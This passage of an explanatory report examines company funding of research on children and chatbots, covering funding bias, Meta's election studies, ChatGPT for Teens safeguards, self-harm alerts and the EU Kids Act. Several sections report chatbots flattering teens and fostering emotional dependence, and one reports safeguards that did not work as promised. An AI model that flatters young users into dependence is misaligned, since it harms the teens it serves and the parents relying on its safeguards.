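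The gap was slightly larger for overall conclusions, at 1.34 times as often. Sponsored studies were also less likely to have conclusions that agreed with their own results. Some of the funding effect therefore arises when researchers interpret their results, and the charter's promise of control over conclusions could help with that.

It would not remove the whole effect. Lundh and colleagues found that, on the usual checks, sponsored studies were about as well designed and carried out as the others. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The extra favorable results must have come from something these checks don't cover. For instance, a company can test its drug against a weak dose of a competitor's, or leave a trial with unfavorable results unpublished.

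Part of the gap may exist because companies pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising, which would make their trials more likely to succeed even without bias. The review shows that sponsorship and favorable results go together, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to bias.

Drug companies must register most trials in advance and submit data to regulators, who can refuse to approve the drug. Research on children's use of chatbots has few such controls, so company funding could influence the results more than it does in drug research. But testing a chatbot costs little, and critics can repeat a company's study within weeks, while a rival drug trial may take years.

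The review is also least informative about harms, which are most of what worries parents about children and AI. Lundh and colleagues estimated that sponsored studies reported reassuring results on side effects and other harms 1.37 times as often as other studies, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might therefore report such results much more often than others, or less often.

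The pledge also pays for research tools, such as questionnaires and benchmarks, which can be biased even though they don't produce findings about a product themselves. The nearest equivalent to testing a drug against too low a dose of a competitor's is a test that makes chatbots look better than they are, such as a benchmark that always states the child's age, which a chatbot may not know in ordinary use. Later studies that used the benchmark could then favor chatbots without any interference from the sponsor.

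Research backed by OpenAI sometimes reports unfavorable results. The company worked with MIT on the trial in which heavier ChatGPT users were lonelier, and it partly funded the benchmark on which chatbots did poorly when nothing showed that a child was asking. These two examples can't rule out a funding effect, since even in medicine many sponsored studies find that a product doesn't work. They do suggest that readers should give sponsored research somewhat less weight rather than dismiss it.

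### Meta's election studies

Social media is a closer comparison than medicine. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected users' politics. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team, which worked with Meta's researchers. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some users' algorithm-ranked feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had hardly changed.

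The project had better safeguards than most company research. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their analysis plans in advance, and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta gave up any right to block a paper because of its findings. These terms include both promises in OpenAI's summary of the charter.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (*Science*, 2023), he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for later ones because the academics were independent only to the extent that Meta allowed. Meta's employees knew what data existed and how the systems worked, while the academics had to rely on what they were told. Meta's staff also handled the raw data and had a large part in organizing the work.

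The academics' main defense is that, under the terms, Meta could not suppress a result it disliked. They also made data available to other researchers through an archive at the University of Michigan. Another, more practical defense is that the experiment could not have happened without Meta's permission, because only Meta could change the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users during an election.

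Both sides have a point, but a later dispute supports Wagner. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed that Meta's emergency measures against misinformation around the election had altered its standard feed during the experiment. The academics had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a standard feed that contained less misinformation than usual. Even if the published numbers were correct, readers could learn little from them about the feed that users had in an ordinary month.

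The same thing could easily happen in research on ChatGPT. Suppose a team compares teens who use the ordinary chatbot with teens who use a safer version, and OpenAI improves the ordinary one halfway through. The difference between the groups will shrink, and the safer version will look less effective. The team can interpret this result correctly only if OpenAI tells it about the change. A promise that researchers control their conclusions doesn't require OpenAI to do so.

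Researchers can also depend on a company for data, not only for money. Meta did not pay the academics, and Wagner's criticism would apply whoever funded their work. If public money replaced OpenAI's $2 million, researchers would still depend on OpenAI as long as it decided who could use its data.

### The case for taking the money

The simplest argument for company funding is that other money is too scarce and too slow. A public research agency may need a year to choose a project, and in that time a company can replace its chatbot more than once. The large number of applications for OpenAI's mental health grants suggests that many researchers have ideas they can't otherwise pay for, although academics apply for most available funding. If a study wouldn't happen without company money, it can be useful even if it is somewhat biased, provided readers know who paid.

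Companies have records that nobody else has, though outsiders can learn a lot without them. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, the version OpenAI introduced in August, and found that its safeguards were not working as promised. Such a test can show that a safeguard fails, but not how many teens have run into the failure. That is a reason for researchers to cooperate with OpenAI more than a reason to take its money, since OpenAI could share data with a team it doesn't fund.

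Another argument for company funding is fairness. Drug companies pay for the trials of their own drugs, and few people think taxpayers should do it for them. OpenAI itself wrote in June that responsibility for young people's safety should not fall mainly on parents or on young people themselves. By the same reasoning, the public should not have to pay to find out whether ChatGPT harms teens. But an obligation to pay for research does not entitle a company to choose the researchers. A government could collect a fee from every AI company and let a public agency spend it on research, and the companies would still be paying.

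OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, already makes grants with fewer conditions. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in grants to 163 American nonprofits, which can spend the money as they see fit and use any company's AI tools or none. These groups provide community services, arts and journalism, so the grants don't show whether the same terms would work for scientific research. But they suggest that OpenAI could drop its stated preference for ChatGPT in the teen program.

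Few people have publicly defended or attacked the youth grants. Natascha Gerlach of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership welcomed the European program, but her organization is one of its recipients. *At OpenAI Forum, Discussion Focuses on Stronger Teen Safety Measures* (Langreo, 2026) covers a panel that included Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, and Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist of everyone.AI. They discussed teen safety at OpenAI's invitation, which does not amount to endorsing its grants. The most detailed criticism is still the SmarterArticles post, though it calls the money real and the questions good.

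### Pooled funds, preregistration and a right to data

In a pooled fund, several donors pay into one account and a separate body decides how to spend the money. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly provide most of its funding, and its own scientific committees choose and review studies of air pollution. Neither the agency nor the carmakers can choose researchers likely to favour them, and researchers have less reason to fear that annoying one donor will prevent their grants from being renewed.

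Pooled funding works less well when all the donors want the same thing. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic paid equal shares into the children's network, none could easily favor its own chatbot, but all three might prefer research on better settings to research on whether young children should use chatbots at all. Including a public agency or a foundation among the donors would help. The mathematics effort that EconoTimes describes includes the Simons Foundation alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Donors should also commit for several years, because a company that can leave after the first embarrassing report can still influence the fund.

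**Preregistration** means that researchers publish their question, main measure and analysis plan before they see the results. For example, a team might measure loneliness, sleep, school grades and friendships, and find that only sleep improves. Without a registered plan, it could write a paper on how a chatbot helps teens sleep and barely mention the rest. If the team had registered loneliness as its main outcome, readers could see that the paper had changed focus. Readers can also use a public registry to find studies that were registered but never reported.

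SmarterArticles criticizes OpenAI for not requiring preregistration in the teen program, a requirement that would be easy to add. The research network could do the same for its tools by having teams state in advance how reliable a questionnaire must be and in which languages it must work, so that no one can lower the standard after a disappointing test. Some journals accept a paper based on its plan, before there are any results, which removes the temptation to withhold a dull finding. Neither practice affects who chose the research question or the team.

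A legal right to data addresses Wagner's complaint most directly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to the public, including minors. If the regulator approves the request, the company must provide the data or propose another way to meet the need. The right covers only services the European Commission has designated, so it doesn't automatically extend to every chatbot. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, which could make it harder for a team that depends on OpenAI's grants to apply.

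Regulators can also demand information from companies. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to hand over material such as statistics on sensitive conversations with minors, according to SmarterArticles. The order lets the agency see this material but doesn't by itself give scientists access to it.

Even with a strong right of access, researchers can request only records that exist, and children's chats need strict protection wherever they end up. Researchers would also still need the company's consent to run experiments on the product, as in Meta's trial. But a right of access would let a team with no company money examine the same records as a team funded by OpenAI and check whether the two teams reached the same answer.

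## How findings could change products and law

Findings protect children only after someone acts on them. OpenAI hopes the network's tools will help inform "safer products and better policy". A company can change its chatbot within weeks of reading a result, but it can also reverse the change a month later without anyone's approval. A law usually takes years, but once it is in force, the company's competitors have to follow it too.

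### ChatGPT for Teens

Findings about ChatGPT would matter most for ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Its main features are parental controls, a study mode, quiet hours and safeguards around self-harm and mental health (Revell, 2026, *OpenAI builds dedicated ChatGPT experience for teens with parental controls*).

OpenAI uses age prediction to decide which users get its protections for minors. Software estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using clues such as how long the account has existed and when its owner is usually active. When the estimate is uncertain, or the user hasn't logged in, ChatGPT applies more protective settings, according to OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026). An adult mistaken for a teen loses some features until they prove their age. Mistaking a teen for an adult is worse,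 because the teen gets none of the safeguards designed for teens. Chatbots also answer children better when they know the user's age, so mistaking a child for an adult makes the answers worse too.

Parents can link their account to their teen's through an email invitation. They can then turn off ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, set hours when the teen can't use it and receive alerts about possible self-harm. These controls depend on parents knowing that their child uses a chatbot. In June, the polling company YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, who are too young for ChatGPT for Teens, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, but parents' answers put the figure at 26% (Galissaire, 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*). Of the children that age who used AI, 14% confided in it.

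Study mode guides a student toward an answer with questions and hints. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues supports this approach, since its tutor-like chatbot avoided harming learning. But when OpenAI launched study mode in 2025, students could switch it off at any time. It would therefore be useful to measure how often they do so the night before homework is due.

### What could justify keeping, changing or removing an alert

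When OpenAI introduced the self-harm alerts in 2025, it said software would flag worrying conversations and trained staff would review them. If a teen seemed to be in acute distress, a parent with a linked account would get an email, text message or phone notification.

A shared tool for this safeguard could combine a set of test conversations, sorted by clinicians into dangerous and harmless, with a short questionnaire asking families what happened after an alert. Researchers could run the conversations on every chatbot that offers alerts.

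The test conversations would show what share of dangerous conversations the software misses and what share of harmless ones it flags. Even a small rate of false alarms matters because real emergencies are rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that also holds for teens, 1,500 out of a million teens with linked accounts would have such a conversation in a given week. If the software caught 80% of them (1,200) and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other teens (about 5,000), only about one flag in five would be right. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a little over half would be right. Staff can remove false alarms before parents hear of them, but only by reading teens' private messages.

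| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| The software catches most dangerous conversations with few false alarms, and families report that teens got help sooner | Keeping the alert |
| It catches direct statements but misses most indirect ones | Retraining the software on indirect signs |
| Most alerts are false, and parents start to ignore them | Raising the threshold or adding reviewers |
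| Teens hide their distress because of the alerts, and fewer get help than in a group with a different safeguard | Removing the alert and using the other safeguard |

The second result is quite likely, since chatbots often failed on indirect signs of suicide risk in the SAFE-Teen tests, although those tests graded replies rather than alerts.

Removing the alerts to parents should require the strongest evidence, because a teen could die if parents miss an emergency. A survey showing that teens dislike the alerts would not be enough. Researchers would need to compare the alerts with another safeguard, such as letting each teen choose in advance which trusted adult ChatGPT should contact. That option might also work better for a teen whose parents are causing the distress.

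### From a finding to a changed product

Suppose a team finds that ChatGPT's software misses most indirect signs. By the time the paper comes out, OpenAI may have replaced the model, and could then truthfully say the result describes an old version. The team can answer this by rerunning the test just before publication, if the tool is cheap enough to use again. The questionnaire for families is harder to repeat and requires OpenAI's help, because only the company knows which families received an alert.

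OpenAI must then decide whether to act. Retraining the software on indirect signs is relatively cheap, and few users would object. But if the team found that a warm, flattering chatbot makes teens dependent, OpenAI could lose users by acting on the result, since people tend to prefer flattering replies, as Cheng and colleagues found. If only one company gives up flattery, it may lose teens to a competitor that keeps it.

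The charter doesn't appear to require signatories to act on findings, since neither OpenAI's summary of it nor the French briefing mentions such a duty. OpenAI writes of collaboration to "translate shared evidence into practical safeguards", but it sets no deadline and doesn't say who would judge whether a safeguard was good enough. Even a duty to respond would help. For example, signatories could promise to state publicly within 90 days whether they accept a finding and what they will change.

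Without such a promise, most of the pressure to act would have to come from outside the company. A school can choose another chatbot. A family's lawyers can use a published finding to argue that a company knew about a danger and failed to fix it, which gives OpenAI a reason to fix flaws that could lead to serious injury. Lawsuits put much less pressure on a company over small, slow effects, such as a teen's essays getting slightly worse each year.

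Someone also has to check that the change works. Common Sense Media's testers found that the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as promised, so the announcement of a new safeguard is weak evidence that children are safer.

### The French proposal to evaluate chatbots like medicines

The French commission on generative AI made the most far-reaching legal proposal. The minister Anne Le Hénanff asked for its work in February 2026, with particular emphasis on protecting minors, and a government advisory council, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, organized the commission. Its nine members, including two psychiatrists, two law professors and an AI researcher, held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations, according to the Conseil's *Protéger sans empêcher* ("protect without preventing").

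The commission wants experts from several fields to evaluate the risks of generative AI before companies sell it to consumers, Xinhua reported in *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026) adds that products would need an evaluation to stay on sale, under a system modeled on the one for medicines, and that professional tools would be exempt. These details are less certain because AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, in this case from a report by the French site 01net.

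Chatbots could be tested and monitored in stages, much as medicines are. A drug company tests a new medicine in the laboratory and then in trials with patients. A regulator weighs the benefits against the risks and approves the drug for particular uses. After the drug goes on sale, doctors and patients report side effects, and the regulator can restrict or withdraw it. For a chatbot, benchmarks and simulated children could take the place of the laboratory tests, followed by a small trial with teens. Usage records and reports from families could reveal problems that appear only after millions of children have used the chatbot.

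The comparison with drug approval has weaknesses. A pill keeps the same formula for decades, whereas a company may update a chatbot every few weeks. If every update needed approval, children would wait months for safety fixes, but if no update did, a company could win approval for a cautious model and then replace it with a flattering one. A sensible rule would require a new evaluation only for larger changes, such as adding a voice or a memory. Regulators also approve a medicine for specific illnesses, while a teen can use the same chatbot for help with algebra, a diet or a breakup. An evaluator could approve the chatbot for tutoring, but could hardly stop the teen from using it for other purposes.

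A regulator would also need a defensible basis for blocking a chatbot. Blocking one over its MinorBench score would partly punish it for giving helpful answers. Tools from the research network could help provide a sounder basis if researchers validated them first.

The commission also asks for strict limits on flattery and excessively human-like design. It wants authorities and accredited researchers to get access to data on training, usage and how companies make money from their models, according to Le Fil IA. With that access, a team studying alerts would no longer have to rely on OpenAI to share data voluntarily.

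None of this is law, and the government can ignore an advisory report, although Macron has called for a similar step, pre-certification. A French rule could also conflict with EU law if it barred a chatbot that other EU countries allowed, so France would probably need an EU-wide rule to put the full system in place.

### The EU Kids Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Kids Act on 17 September 2026. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and either can change it. The act was still a proposal when Galissaire wrote about it in early November, so it does not yet oblige OpenAI to do anything.

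The best-known part of the proposal is an age limit that would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain social networks and video platforms, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Children under 13 could not have social media accounts at all, according to LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Two days before the launch, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* described a similar ban for chatbots, based on a draft. The published proposal regulates the design of chatbots instead, so a fourteen-year-old could still use ChatGPT.

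Article 14 contains the main duties for chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, companies would have to:

- avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- stop reusing information from a minor's earlier chats by default, except where safety requires it;
- assess risks before release and keep monitoring them afterward, though small companies would not have to do the monitoring;
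- make a chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game easy to opt out of, and neither switch it on automatically nor display it prominently.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The duty in Article 14 is narrower. Roeingh points out that it doesn't ban emotional engagement, so companies and regulators would have to work out when attachment becomes dependency. In his example, a companion chatbot tells a lonely child it missed her and will always be there. Each message may look harmless, but after weeks of them she may rely on the chatbot instead of other people.

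The research network could be most useful to lawmakers by helping companies and regulators agree on how to measure dependency. Without an agreed measure, neither can show whether a design is likely to create it. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured dependency only in adults, over four weeks. A regulator would need a questionnaire that works for both 10-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and data collected over a long enough period to show a habit forming.

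The memory rule would also benefit from a test. The proposal restricts memory because a chatbot that remembers a girl's quarrels and favorite songs can seem like somebody who knows her. But Roeingh notes that a chatbot without memory could miss the importance of a vague message from a child who had disclosed suicidal thoughts the previous evening. The safety exception is meant for such cases. Researchers could compare a chatbot with no memory, one with full memory and one that keeps only safety information, and measure dependency and missed warnings.

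Evidence can affect how a law is applied even after it passes. The Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025, the European Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how platforms could do this, as Galissaire describes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). If the Kids Act gets similar guidelines, they could name an accepted questionnaire or benchmark, and officials could replace it with a better one without amending the law.

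Findings could still fail to reach the law if the network publishes after Parliament and the member states have settled the text. Lawmakers may also quote a striking number without checking where it came from. A well-designed rule can fail too if national regulators have no staff to run the tests.

### What OpenAI wants from lawmakers

OpenAI supports binding rules on AI and children, and in June 2026 it set out nine principles for them. Companies would have to estimate users' ages, apply protective settings when in doubt and assess the risks and benefits for young people every year. Parents would get easy-to-use controls. The principles also include independent audits, government enforcement and a ban on targeted advertising to minors. Common audit standards would let one country use another's results.

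The same statement called for an international youth AI safety institute, which could be a new body or an existing national AI institute with a global mandate. It would share research and guidance between summits. OpenAI wants it to build on Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which the OpenAI Foundation supports. The international institute could maintain the network's tools after the first grants end, though it would face the same questions about independence if its money came mainly from AI companies.

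OpenAI's positions are close to the Kids Act on some points and differ on others.

| | OpenAI's proposals | Kids Act proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Prohibit manipulative design that targets minors | Prohibit simulated relationships likely to create dependency |
| Memory of earlier chats | Parents can turn it off | Off by default for minors, except for safety |
| Risk assessment | Every year, with testing before release | Before release, with monitoring afterward |

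In one passage, OpenAI's blueprint says companies should not build AI that would "intentionally encourage emotional overreliance". The word "intentionally" is missing elsewhere in the blueprint, but it could make a large difference in a law. If a law required proof of intent, a study showing that teens had become dependent would prove little without evidence of what the designers wanted. The Kids Act uses the word "likely" instead, which would make the study itself central evidence. Lawmakers who want research to count should therefore prefer the Kids Act's wording.

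In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill, supported by Common Sense Media, that would have restricted companion chatbots for children. He wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally keep minors from using such products at all. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then proposed competing ballot measures, which they merged in January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It included age checks, parental controls, independent safety audits and a ban on advertising aimed at children. The two organizations appear to have later dropped the ballot campaign in favor of a bill in the state legislature. A law passed that way would be easier to update when new findings arrive, because California's legislature can change a voter-approved law only as that law allows or with voters' approval.

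### Rules now or better evidence first

On 6 July 2026, the day before governments launched the children's coalition, more than 50 organizations and experts called for ten measures on AI and children. The 5Rights Foundation coordinated the statement and Amnesty International joined it, according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026). The signatories want companies to show that systems affecting children are safe before selling them, and to face meaningful penalties for violations. They argue that governments already accepted these obligations under the Convention on the Rights of the Child. In June, campaigners had also pressed G7 leaders to act, according to Digital Journal's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026).

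They argue for acting now partly as a precaution. A study that follows 13-year-olds for five years ends when they are adults, and any harm it finds will already have happened to them. Companies also hold much of the missing data, so waiting for it could let them delay regulation by refusing to share it.

OpenAI is the clearest advocate of rules that follow the evidence and preserve access. It has asked for a European approach that is "practical, evidence-led", and argues in its blueprint that access to safe AI should be seen as a right. Newsom's veto shows that concern about access isn't limited to companies that sell chatbots. A hasty rule could take a patient AI tutor away from a student whose school has no math teacher, or push a lonely teen from ChatGPT to a less careful chatbot run by a company that ignores European law.

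OpenAI's and 5Rights' positions overlap. OpenAI supports both research and legislation, and says companies should address risks "before harm occurs". Leanda Barrington Leach, who heads 5Rights, says children aren't asking anyone to block AI innovation. Both organizations joined the Beneficial AI for Children effort in 2025, and 5Rights was a founding signatory of its call to action, according to 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights joins global call to make AI safe for children*.

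The proposals differ mainly over what should happen when nobody knows whether a product is safe. If no researcher had studied a talking toy for five-year-olds, precertification would keep it out of the shops until the manufacturer showed that it was safe, whereas a law that requires evidence of harm before restricting a product would allow its sale until somebody else showed that it was dangerous. OpenAI's proposal lies in between, since the manufacturer would have to assess the risks but wouldn't need an outside body's permission to sell the toy.

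The best time to act depends on the harm. Lawmakers have no good reason to wait on fake sexual images of children. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) proposed stronger American protections against AI-enabled sexual exploitation. The effect of homework help depends on a chatbot's design, so a broad ban would probably do damage that a rule based on better trials could avoid. Emotional dependence is a harder case because the evidence about teens is limited but the possible harm is serious. A general duty to avoid it, with details left to guidelines, seems better than a ban or several more years without rules.

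Europe's timetable leaves some time for this. The Digital Services Act took 38 months from proposal to full application. At that pace, the Kids Act would apply from about November 2029. A questionnaire that researchers begin testing in 2027 could be ready for the guidelines, but today's 14-year-olds would be 17 when the law applied and would have spent most of their adolescence without its protection.
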